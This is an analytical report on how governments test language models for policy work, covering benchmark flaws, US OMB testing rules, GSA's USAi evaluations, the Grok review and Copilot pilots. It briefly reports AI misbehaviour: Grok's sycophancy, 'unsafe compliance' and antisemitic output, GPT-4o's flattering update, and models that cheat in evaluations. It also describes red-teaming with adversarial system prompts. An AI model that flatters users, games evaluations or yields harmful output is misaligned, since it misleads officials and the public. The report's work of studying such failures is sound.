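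Four outside experts checked 120 of the questions and judged 96.1% of the answers correct. If this rate holds for the whole set, about 800 answers are wrong. One published example asks how much a local government pays if a $2 million project has an 80% federal share and its cost rises by 1.91%. The official answer is $7,640, which is the local share of the extra $38,200. Read literally, the question asks for the local share of the full $2,038,200, which is $407,640. The researchers may have shortened a clearer question for the example, but a model that read this version carefully would be marked wrong.

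An answer key can also be too narrow. In GPS-Bench, a party counts as affected only if the public record names it or records an effect on it. A model loses points for identifying a group missing from the record, although this could be the most useful part of its answer. POLIS-Bench has a similar problem when it asks for solutions. Its grading rules penalize an answer for including information that isn't in the reference, so a good proposal could cause an answer to be marked wrong.

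### Grading a contested judgement

An appendix to GPS-Bench shows how answers can differ when a question calls for judgement. Le and colleagues took 11 governance failures that official inquiries or similar reports had examined, and used each report's account of which safeguard had failed as the correct answer. The possible answers included weak enforcement, a lack of independent verification and a lack of backup. A language model given only neutral facts about each case agreed with the report in 8 of the 11. The researchers had already labelled eight of the cases themselves, and had agreed with the report in only four. This check used an earlier version of their system and doesn't affect the main scores.

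These results are only weak evidence that the model was the better analyst. On the eight cases that both it and the researchers labelled, the model was right five times and the researchers four. The model was also right on all three cases that the researchers hadn't labelled, but it may have reproduced some answers from its training data. Those three cases were the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme and Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal, all of which received heavy press coverage.

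The researchers' four mismatches matter more to anyone who uses a benchmark. If their labels had been the answer key for the eight cases, a model that agreed with every official report would have scored 50%, while one that copied the researchers' judgements would have scored 100%.

Using the official reports as the answer key doesn't fully solve this. For Fukushima and a major blackout, the reports emphasised weak enforcement, while the researchers chose a lack of resilience as the explanation. Both could be right, since a regulator can fail to enforce a rule that would have required better backup. An inquiry may also emphasise enforcement because part of its job is to establish who was responsible.

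Agreement between graders is also inconclusive. A second model, given the researchers' descriptions of 57 cases, chose the same failed safeguard as the researchers in 77% of them, but those descriptions already reflected the researchers' view of what had gone wrong.

On questions like these, a score mainly measures agreement with the person who wrote the answer key. Benchmark designers can show this by having several people label each case separately and publishing how often they agree. If two answers are defensible, the scoring should accept both or exclude the case.

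### Why a score may not carry over to an office

A model may have seen the answers in training. Le and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as their main model because its training data was supposed to end in September 2021, well before the policies in the test. When they asked it about six outcomes from 2023 or later, it still got four right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six. Some of GPT-3.5's correct answers could have been lucky guesses, but the researchers treat them as leaks. A stated cut-off date is not enough to rule out leaks.

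Training on part of a benchmark causes a related problem when the test items draw on the same texts as the training items. In POLIS-Bench, each policy text provides about three items, and Yang and colleagues split the items at random between training and testing. With 2,500 of the 3,058 items used for training, about 97% of the test items would share a text with at least one training item. The small models' success against GPT-4 may therefore be partly due to training on items about the same texts.

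PolicyBench avoids this by putting all the questions about a policy in either the training set or the test set. Even so, when Bao and colleagues trained a small model on part of the benchmark, its score on US recall questions rose from 23% to 35%. The model hadn't trained on any questions about the test policies, so much of the gain probably came from learning how the questions work. An office that saw only the higher score might think the model knew more about US policy.

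Multiple-choice questions make analysis look easier than it is. In one PolicyBench question, the model must choose which part of Washington, DC's housing strategy conflicts with a federal official's goal of reducing reliance on government aid. The answer is funding for emergency rental assistance. A model can find the answer by comparing the options, but an analyst would first have to notice the conflict. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyBench relies mainly on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which don't capture the ambiguity and value judgements of real policy work.

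Open answers avoid that problem but are harder to grade. PolicyBench assigns each open answer two graders, chosen at random from four models that also take the test, so each of the four grades about half of its own open answers. One of them is DeepSeek-R1, which scored highest overall. The effect on its score may be small, since two graders share the marking and most questions have fixed answers, but using graders that weren't being tested would have removed the doubt.

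A formula can be a worse grader than a model. One of POLIS-Bench's two scores is the average similarity between every sentence in the answer and every sentence in the reference, calculated from lists of numbers that represent each sentence's meaning. Suppose the reference has two sentences with a similarity of 0.3 to each other. A perfect copy scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1)/4 = 0.65. An answer that leaves out the second sentence scores (1 + 0.3)/2, which is also 0.65. If the second sentence contains the exception to a rule, the score won't show that it is missing. Yang and colleagues also use a model grader, which is more likely to detect the omission.

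Finally, a benchmark may test a bare model, and its score can overstate how well the finished tool an office uses will perform. In GPS-Bench, GPT-3.5 scored 0.77 on who gains and who loses when it considered all the affected parties at once. When the researchers built the same model into separate agents, one for each party, each agent received less of the context, and the system scored 0.65.

Amsterdam's suite has a gap of this kind. The city's advisory board wanted to know how well models answer questions using text retrieved from the city's own documents, because many government tools work this way. Retrieval is not one of the six things the first version measures.

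### A review of benchmarks for agents

Agents that carry out whole tasks are even harder to test. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues set out what a useful benchmark for government agents would need (2026 conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, IASEAI).

They propose six criteria for benchmarks. The tasks should depend on one another, as the steps of a real process do. The tasks should also be realistic and come from public-sector work, or at least be subject to the same legal and procedural demands. The benchmark should report overall performance, cost and fairness, for example whether results differ between groups of people.

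The researchers collected more than 1,300 papers and began their final count with 640. Of these, 518 tested agents. Of those 518, 308 used realistic tasks, and 94 of the 308 also linked the tasks into a process. Only eight of the 94 dealt with public-sector work, in areas such as courts, climate finance and security. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness, so no benchmark met all six criteria.

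The count also depends on a language model, which sorted the papers. When the researchers labelled a sample of 54 papers themselves, they found linked tasks in 8.8%, while the model's figure was 27.3%, so the count of 94 is probably too high. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this makes their conclusion safer, since a lenient grader would be more likely to find a complete benchmark. But the model classified fewer papers as public-sector work than people did (15.2% against 23.5%), so it may have wrongly excluded some. Stronger support for their conclusion is that only one of the 518 papers, on any subject, reported both cost and fairness.

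A benchmark that meets none of the six criteria can still be useful. The researchers intend the list as a guide to how much weight to give a score. Some gaps are easier to fill than others. An agency can work out the cost from a short trial, but measuring fairness takes a carefully designed test.

### What an agency can use them for

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling models out. If a model often misreads short, clean policy questions, it is unlikely to do better with a messy file. An agency can also drop a model that shows strong social bias or costs too much.

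Benchmarks can also show whether a model has changed. An office can run the same questions before and after an update, with the same settings and system prompt, and investigate any drop in the score. It needs several runs each time, because Le and colleagues found that identical runs disagreed on a fifth of the predictions in their smallest test, even at a temperature of 0.

A benchmark score is a poor guide to how many errors a tool will make on one office's documents. A tool that scores 66% on PolicyBench could get more or less than a third of an agency's briefings wrong, because the agency's questions may be easier or harder than the benchmark's and the tool may retrieve the wrong text. One error may also matter far more than another. The long-document tests and the foreign-policy benchmarks can likewise compare models, but they don't predict an office's error rate.

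Many small agencies can't test their own tools well. Amsterdam set up an advisory board of nine experts, interviewed 18 people and surveyed 429 chatbot users before it finished its test suite. A small town may have no one who can do even part of that work. A poor local test can also be falsely reassuring. A tool that gets 10% of answers wrong has a 12% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 20 questions.

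Offices that share tests can split the cost, and specialists can check the tests more thoroughly than one office could. Shared tests also help officials who would struggle with technical results. Staff in Amsterdam told Samson and colleagues that they couldn't relate raw benchmark scores to their own work and would be tempted to pick the highest-scoring model. The city's public overview therefore uses simple ratings, and smaller councils can consult it for free.

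I think this is a good reason to use shared tests as a first step. They would be more useful if public bodies built them around tasks they have in common, such as simplifying letters to residents, and kept some questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. A small agency with limited time could use the shared results to choose two or three models, then test those on a few dozen of its own documents. This could reveal a tool that regularly misses the local rules, though it wouldn't give the agency a precise error rate.

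## Which tests do the rules require before deployment?

A US federal agency must test an AI tool on its intended task before deployment only if the tool counts as high-impact. Most tools for analytical work probably don't. Separate rules on buying AI cover more of these tools, but they let the vendor supply much of the evidence. The rules come from three memos by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

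| Memo | Which AI it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, April 2025 | High-impact AI | The agency tests the AI before deployment and follows six other practices |
| M-25-22, April 2025 | Most AI that agencies buy | The agency tests what vendors offer, as far as practicable |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Language models that agencies buy | The vendor supplies documents about the model |

### The duty to test high-impact AI

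Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the text of M-25-21, calls AI high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for certain decisions or actions. These are ones with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
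- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive information

The memo also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, eligibility for benefits and federal hiring. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

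The memo requires an agency to run tests before deployment that reflect the results it expects in the real world. If the agency has no access to the model's code or data, as with most commercial models, it must send the model questions and examine the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The memo doesn't set a minimum number of test cases or a maximum error rate, and it doesn't require agencies to publish the results. An agency could arguably comply with a test of 20 questions, which an error-prone tool could pass by luck.

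The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, data, costs and possible harms. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk. The other five practices are monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The agency has to reassess the tool after any change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A developer's update to the underlying model could be such a change, but the agency can't respond to an update it doesn't know about, and OpenAI didn't proactively announce its GPT-4o update.

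Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, and the agency follows the practices where it can. This exemption could matter a lot, because most of the uses in the 2025 inventory were still pilots or at an earlier stage, according to FedScoop. A chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew it every year. The National Archives says it will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", National Law Review reports.

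The intelligence agencies don't have to follow any of these practices, although Vought encourages them to. Their analysts must still meet the standards of ICD 203.

### What is a "principal basis"?

Whether an analytical use of AI is high-impact depends mostly on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision, a term M-25-21 doesn't define. The memo says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, as long as its output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

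The purchasing memo makes the threshold less clear. A footnote in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) says that "high-impact AI" has the same meaning as in M-25-21, but then describes it as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision. A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so an official who reads only the purchasing memo could wrongly conclude that a system is not high-impact.

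The most detailed official reading comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), OPM takes the view that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. OPM considers the use high-impact if the official approves an AI draft without a substantive, documented review. The memo covers only hiring and is not an official OMB determination, although OPM consulted OMB. Its reasoning can still be tried on analytical tools.

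Suppose HUD, the housing department, uses a model to summarise 10,000 comments on a rule about who qualifies for rental assistance. Rulemaking isn't one of the 15 categories, so the tool isn't presumed to be high-impact. But the rule clearly affects access to housing, so whether the tool is high-impact depends on whether the summary is a principal basis for the rule.

The summary isn't a principal basis if HUD's lawyers read all the comments and use it only to organise their replies. If they write the replies from the summary alone, OPM's reasoning suggests that it is one, at least for the department's claim to have answered every significant comment. In practice, the lawyers might read only the comments that the tool flagged. The decision to ignore the others would then rest entirely on the tool. That seems enough to make its output a principal basis, though an agency could argue that the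 rule rests on the statute and the evidence.

SweetREX, HUD's deregulation tool, is closer to the threshold for high-impact AI. Removing a housing rule can affect people's access to housing, so the effect is significant enough to qualify. OPM's reasoning would still exclude the tool if a lawyer reads the statute before agreeing with its output, but the tool would be high-impact if staff simply accept that output. On hiring, Kupor warns against recorded reasons that merely restate the AI's. HUD's instructions made deletion the easier choice, which increased the risk that staff would accept the tool's output without checking it.

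The duty is hardest to apply to a briefing. If a model drafts two pages for the housing secretary on whether to start work on the rule, the secretary's choice has no immediate legal effect and also depends on the budget, politics and other advice. Nobody could easily show that the briefing was a principal basis for the final rule. Yet the briefing could influence the rule more than any later document, for example by leaving out an option that nobody raises again.

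The list of presumed categories also treats similar tasks differently. It includes translation for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision, so a tool that translates a comment from Spanish could be on the list, while a tool that summarizes the same comment in one line is not. M-25-21 counts AI that "merely informs" a decision as a source of risk, and inaccurate or misleading output as one of the causes, but the duty to test doesn't cover all such AI.

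OPM's reading also has a practical problem. Under it, whether a tool is high-impact depends on how carefully people review its output, but the agency has to classify the tool before deployment, when it can only guess how careful they will be. Reviewers who start out reading every source may stop after a few months of good results.

For résumé screening, Kupor partly resolves this by requiring agencies to establish the tool's accuracy through sampling and quality checks, so an agency still needs to do some testing to show that the exemption applies.

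### How agencies have applied the threshold

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the seven practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and its report, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes very uneven progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA had only one high-impact use and said it had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review wasn't finished.

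Some agencies changed the classification instead. The Department of Energy had listed Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at one of its laboratories as high-impact. In April it relabelled both as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. The department didn't respond to FedScoop, so its reasons are unknown, but they may have been good. A general-purpose assistant is hard to classify because one employee may use it to edit an email and another to assess a grant.

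Energy also had one of the few waivers. It waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, a task close to analytical work. The tool wasn't classified as high-impact, so it may not have needed the waiver.

Five departments had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. They included Transportation, which plans to draft rules with Gemini, and Health and Human Services, whose grant notices cited articles that appeared to be invented. An updated inventory might not have listed drafting rules or writing grant notices as high-impact uses.

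Across the government, agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact and decided that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not. These counts come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a copy of OMB's data. They can't show how many of the 110 decisions were right. FedScoop found that some agencies take much more elaborate steps than others to classify their uses, so two agencies could label the same tool differently.

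An agency may classify a tool as high-impact and still not test it properly. The Treasury's tax inspector general reviewed five high-impact uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality testing. Staff said they had checked the data, and they may have, but without records nobody outside the team could tell what the tests had covered.

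### The rules on buying AI

M-25-22 requires agencies to test, "to the greatest extent practicable", any AI system that a vendor offers them, whether or not it is high-impact. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose its own test data, as similar as possible to the data it will use in practice. The vendor shouldn't have access to the test data, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of public benchmarks. Contracts must let the agency keep testing the product after purchase. OMB also encourages agencies to have vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short.

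For analytical work, this is a better rule than M-25-21, because it applies whether or not the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. Its main weakness is that it ties testing to the purchase. An agency may buy a chatbot for all its staff and test it on general questions. If an office starts using it to summarise public comments a year later, there is no new purchase, so the chatbot won't be tested for that task unless someone uses the right to keep testing.

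The memo also exempts common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors, according to AGORA's archived copy, *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025). It would probably still cover a word processor that people use mainly for its AI. The memo doesn't govern AI that contractors use incidentally and by their own choice, so it might not apply to a consultant who used a chatbot to find citations for a report, as Deloitte did in Canada. Agencies can close this gap by requiring contractors to disclose their use of AI, and the memo tells them to consider when to do so.

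The newest memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers any language model that an agency buys, whatever its intended use. It sets out two principles from an executive order of July 2025. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars them from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas".

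The vendor must supply at least four things: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data (often called a model card), instructions for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for:

- the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts
- benchmark scores for honesty, or for accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions
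- the system prompt's instructions for handling incomplete or contradictory information
- features that make the model cite its sources

None of this requires the agency to run its own tests on the model. Hickok criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must change only where practicable. The vendor's documents help an agency compare models before it runs its own tests. They are a poor replacement for those tests because the vendor doesn't know the agency's documents or how its staff will phrase questions.

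Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Failures that the US rules do not name

None of the three memos mentions sycophancy or performance on long documents. M-26-04's optional scores for honesty and for accuracy on ambiguous questions come closest to covering sycophancy. An honesty benchmark could test whether the model changes its answer under pressure, but it doesn't have to. A model card might include a long-document score if the vendor chose to run the test and report the result.

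The neutrality principle could permit some sycophancy. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. If an official's question hints at a partisan answer and the model supplies it, the developer has arguably complied. The truth-seeking principle would still apply to any false claims, but many biased briefings contain only true statements.

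The general wording leaves agencies free to test for these failures. A test that reflects real-world results should include long files if staff will upload them, and leading questions if staff will ask them. But an agency can leave out both and still comply with the memos.

### Rules in other countries

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the European Union's AI Act set binding rules for some government uses of AI. Canada also has a separate, advisory guide on generative AI. Britain has the AI Playbook, which is guidance, and a standard that requires departments to publish records about certain algorithmic tools. Australia has a policy for the responsible use of AI in government and a technical standard that covers evaluation. Singapore has voluntary guidance on testing applications built on language models.

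| | Who tests | What and when | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The department | Tools that make or assist administrative decisions about clients, before launch | The impact assessment and, for riskier tools, at least a summary of a peer review |
| EU | Mainly the system's provider | High-risk systems, before sale or use, with the duties due from December 2027 | An entry in a database for most systems, without full test results |
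| UK | Departments, under guidance | AI tools, before launch and during use | A record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly |
| Australia | Agencies, under the technical standard | AI systems, before deployment and during use | A general statement about the agency's use of AI |
| Singapore | Developers and deployers, voluntarily | Language-model applications, before launch | Nothing is compulsory |

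Canada's threshold is wider than the American one in that its directive covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it, so a department can't avoid the rules by saying that a person made the decision. But the directive applies only to administrative decisions about a client, meaning a person or organisation that the government serves. It therefore covers a tool that helps decide someone's benefit claim, but probably not one that summarises comments on the benefit rules.

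The EU's AI Act has stricter testing requirements than M-25-21, because providers must choose their metrics and thresholds before they test a high-risk system. However, its high-risk areas are mainly ones such as benefits, employment, policing and migration. Even in these areas, the Act exempts some systems that don't profile people and only do preparatory work for an assessment, a description that would fit much internal analysis.

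The British record comes closest to covering analytical work, since a consultation tool can significantly influence a decision that affects the public. But it requires only disclosure, so a department could comply by describing a weak test. The detailed evaluations of Consult and CAT went well beyond what the record requires.

Neither the Canadian directive nor the EU's Act mentions sycophancy or long-document performance. The Act does require providers to help the people overseeing a high-risk system stay aware of automation bias. Singapore's guidance is voluntary, but it includes tests for fabrication, so it is more useful than the binding rules to an office deciding what to test for.

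### Should internal analysis have lighter rules?

The main argument for lighter rules is that caution also does harm. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* argues that an employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing AI, while the benefits go to other parts of the agency. Many people therefore do nothing, and the government takes an average of 87 days to hire someone. In Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026), Gabe Menchaca of the Niskanen Center, a former OMB official, also describes agencies as extremely risk-averse and says they often wait for permission even when they are already free to experiment.

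Supporters of lighter rules can add that internal drafts already go through review. Lawyers and the White House review a draft rule, the public comments on it, and a court may examine it afterwards. Several people therefore have a chance to find an error in a model's draft before it affects anyone.

The opposing argument is that a tool can shape a decision without making it. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that an AI summary and recommendation will strongly influence whether someone gets a job, yet may escape the safeguards. The same applies to policy, where a single briefing can affect millions of people. Existing review is also worst at catching omissions. Anex-Ries and OPM's memo both point out that a high-impact label doesn't ban a tool.

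Treating all influence on policy as high-impact would be too broad, because search engines and spreadsheets influence policy too. An agency that had to complete an impact assessment for every draft would soon stop using the tools or stop reporting them. Some of the seven practices, such as offering an appeal, also make little sense for internal work, since it isn't clear who would appeal against a briefing.

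But these objections apply to the whole package of practices, and testing is only one of them. An office can run a tool on a hundred old cases without setting up an appeals process. M-25-22 already separates the two when an agency buys AI, and OMB could do the same for later uses. It could reasonably require testing whenever officials will rely on a summary, list or draft without reading the material behind it. That rule would cover the comment summariser and many briefings, but not a tool that only corrects grammar. It would also be easier to apply than the "principal basis" standard, because an office usually knows beforehand whether it expects staff to read all 10,000 comments.

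## How do governments test models in practice, and do the results decide?

US agencies can leave part of their testing to the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a website it calls an "evaluation suite", where staff can try models from several companies before their agency buys one. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). GSA tests each model before adding it to the site, so rejecting one bad model could protect all of these agencies.

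### How a model gets onto USAi

GSA runs three evaluations on a model before staff can try it, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). The first checks safety, for example whether the model produces hate speech. The second measures how well it answers questions, and the third is red-teaming.

GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained some of the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The testers run a model without a system prompt to see how it behaves by default, then repeat the tests with a system prompt and again with a "negative" one, presumably written to bring out bad behaviour. Comparing the results helps to show whether a problem lies in the model itself, as it does when hate speech appears without a system prompt. If hate speech appears only under the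 negative prompt, an agency can lower the risk by controlling the system prompt.

The results go to a safety board, which considers whether a "family" of models meets its standards. Approving whole families saves work, but models in the same family can behave very differently, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 reportedly did on a test with long documents. So a family's approval is weak evidence about the next model in it, unless GSA tests that model too.

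Once a model is on USAi, agency staff can compare it with other models on their own work and see which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. Each agency gets its own copy of the platform, and GSA can't see other agencies' usage data. This protects confidential work, but it also means that if one model makes the same mistake at ten agencies, GSA won't notice unless the agencies report it.

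GSA officials have given agencies different messages about how much testing they still have to do. In September 2025 its chief information officer, David Shive, said users were obliged to verify what the market sells them, and that the scores were only a baseline. A year later GSA had begun to charge for USAi. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, said GSA handled the "boring" work, including testing, so that teams could "just rapidly turn the key". Shive's advice is better for analytical work, because GSA's three evaluations can't show whether a tool will find the termination clauses in a particular department's contracts.

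### What the agreement with NIST has produced

In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates leading models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says that the centre will help GSA and other agencies measure how models perform in real federal work, with guidelines for assessing a model before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA also promised checklists that other agencies could use for their own missions.

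The guidelines and checklists would be useful, because the White House's rules require agencies to test high-impact AI but don't specify how many cases to use or how many errors to accept. But by early November 2026, neither seemed to be public. The highlights on NIST's page for the centre, now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are a post about models that cheat in evaluations and an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The two agencies may have shared methods privately, which could improve USAi but wouldn't help an office that wants to design its own test.

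*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has also built a platform that grades models on exclusive data. However, no public information connects the platform to the agreement with GSA.

The centre may also give little attention to the failures that matter most in office work. Its national security evaluations focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model that poses none of these risks can still leave a legal objection out of a summary of comments.

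### The Grok case

xAI's Grok is the clearest public example of a model doing badly in GSA's tests. Official statements show when GSA and the Pentagon bought or deployed it, but most of what is known about their reasons comes from unnamed sources.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and produced antisemitic posts after someone apparently added an instruction to its system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims. GSA left Grok out when it launched USAi the next month, but an agency spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* that a model's absence was not a final decision. At the time, Whitman's team was testing Grok 3 and Grok 4 for the safety board, and Grok was still under review in mid-September.

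Later that month, GSA signed an agreement with xAI that offers any agency Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 until March 2027. GSA praised the price and xAI's promise of dedicated engineers, but didn't mention any test results. It is unclear whether the safety board had reached a decision by then.

The results became public in February 2026, when the Wall Street Journal described an internal GSA report on Grok-4. According to The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*, which summarises the story, the report concluded that the model fell short of the "safety and alignment expectations" for general use by federal agencies, and that it was sycophantic and easily corrupted by biased data. The report does not seem to be public, so these findings are known only through the press.

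The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes another passage, which says that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". "Unguarded" probably means tested without a protective system prompt, so an agency that added a good prompt and filters might get better behaviour than the report describes. System prompts don't reliably fix sycophancy, so that failure is harder to dismiss in this way. But the quoted passages give no flip rate or number of test cases, so nobody outside the agency can tell how Grok compared with other models.

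Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency had "followed established procedures" and would keep Grok "on schedule", which probably means on the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's list of products that agencies can buy at agreed prices. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the department looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, "in the very near future". In the quoted remarks, neither man disputed the findings or explained why they were acceptable.

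The Journal's unnamed sources said that GSA had kept Grok off USAi largely because of safety concerns, and that officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site anyway. The site did show the logo while offering only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, which fits this account but doesn't prove that safety was the reason. The sources also described a classified 2024 review by the National Security Agency that found security concerns specific to Grok. They said that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, had resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought. Johnson only referred the Journal to a post praising his team.

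The Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services were already using Grok, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*, which also says that the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring Grok's application for a high-level security authorisation. But demand seems to have been weak. The Star's *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a lack of enthusiasm for Grok across the government. Agencies may have avoided it because of its reputation, quality or security, so the low demand doesn't show that they had read GSA's report.

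The Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that Grok would go live in the department that month, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). It is unclear whether testing caused the delay. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, which allows a system to handle sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns the security of the system that stores and processes the data, not whether the model agrees with its users too readily.

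The version on GenAI.mil may also be newer than the one GSA tested. Almost a year had passed since the purchasing agreement, so xAI could have fixed some of the problems. In May 2026, xAI had also agreed to let the Commerce Department test its models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Pentagon promised to deploy Grok after the bad report and has not published a better one, but this does not establish that it deployed a model that had failed GSA's tests.

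If the unnamed sources are right, the tests kept Grok off USAi, but they didn't stop GSA from selling it. GSA could reply that a purchasing agreement only makes a model available and that each agency must still judge the risk, as Shive has said. This division of work is fair if the agencies receive the test results. According to the Journal's sources, the report went to top officials at GSA, and nothing public shows that it also went to the agencies that could buy Grok for 42 cents.

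### Pilots as a form of testing

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began piloting Grok at the end of June 2025, using it to answer questions, summarise information and create documents. Months later, the Energy Department's inventory still listed the pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as in progress, according to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok*. US rules allow some small pilots to start before this work is finished, and governments elsewhere have also used pilots as their main test. The largest published pilots are of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams.

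Australia's Digital Transformation Agency organised a trial in the first half of 2024. Britain's Government Digital Service ran a cross-government trial in late 2024 and published its findings in June 2025. Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot over the same months as that trial.

| Pilot | Participants | Time and satisfaction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government trial | 20,000 staff in 12 organisations | Users reported saving 26 minutes a day on average, and 82% would not want to give the tool up | No scoring of the output |
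| UK Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | 72% of respondents were satisfied | Users and non-users compared on set tasks; 22% of respondents said they had noticed fabrications |
| Australian government trial | About 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies | 69% of respondents said they worked faster, and 86% wanted to keep the tool | 61% of respondents said that their work had improved |

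All three pilots asked staff about time and satisfaction, but only the Department for Business and Trade compared the quality of work done with and without the tool. Copilot users summarised reports faster and more accurately than non-users. They also wrote better emails, but saved very little time on them. They produced slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. In Excel data analysis, they were slower and less accurate. The department found no good evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

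These mixed results are more useful to an office than the 26-minute figure. They suggest that the office could let staff use Copilot for first summaries but not for spreadsheets, at least until it had tested a newer version. The 26 minutes is the average time users believed they saved across all their work. It doesn't show which tasks the tool helped with, or how much of the saved time other people later spent on corrections.

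Australia's Treasury ran a smaller trial with 218 staff, who used Copilot less than they had expected to. Like the larger trial, it relied mainly on surveys and interviews. The Australian corporate regulator's blind test of summaries was much smaller than either, but it provides more evidence about accuracy.

Surveys are a poor way to measure fabrication because staff can report only the fabrications they notice. If two offices received the same number of invented figures from the same tool, but only one checked for them, the tool would look safer in the office that didn't check. The 22% in the British pilot is therefore the share of people who noticed a problem, not an error rate. Satisfaction scores can also mislead, as users' approval did when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering.

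Unlike GSA's evaluations, pilots can show how a tool handles staff's own documents and badly worded questions, and whether anyone still uses it after the first week. An agency could also measure accuracy during a pilot by having a specialist check a random sample of the output against the sources. Checking 200 summaries would give the agency an error rate as well as a satisfaction score.

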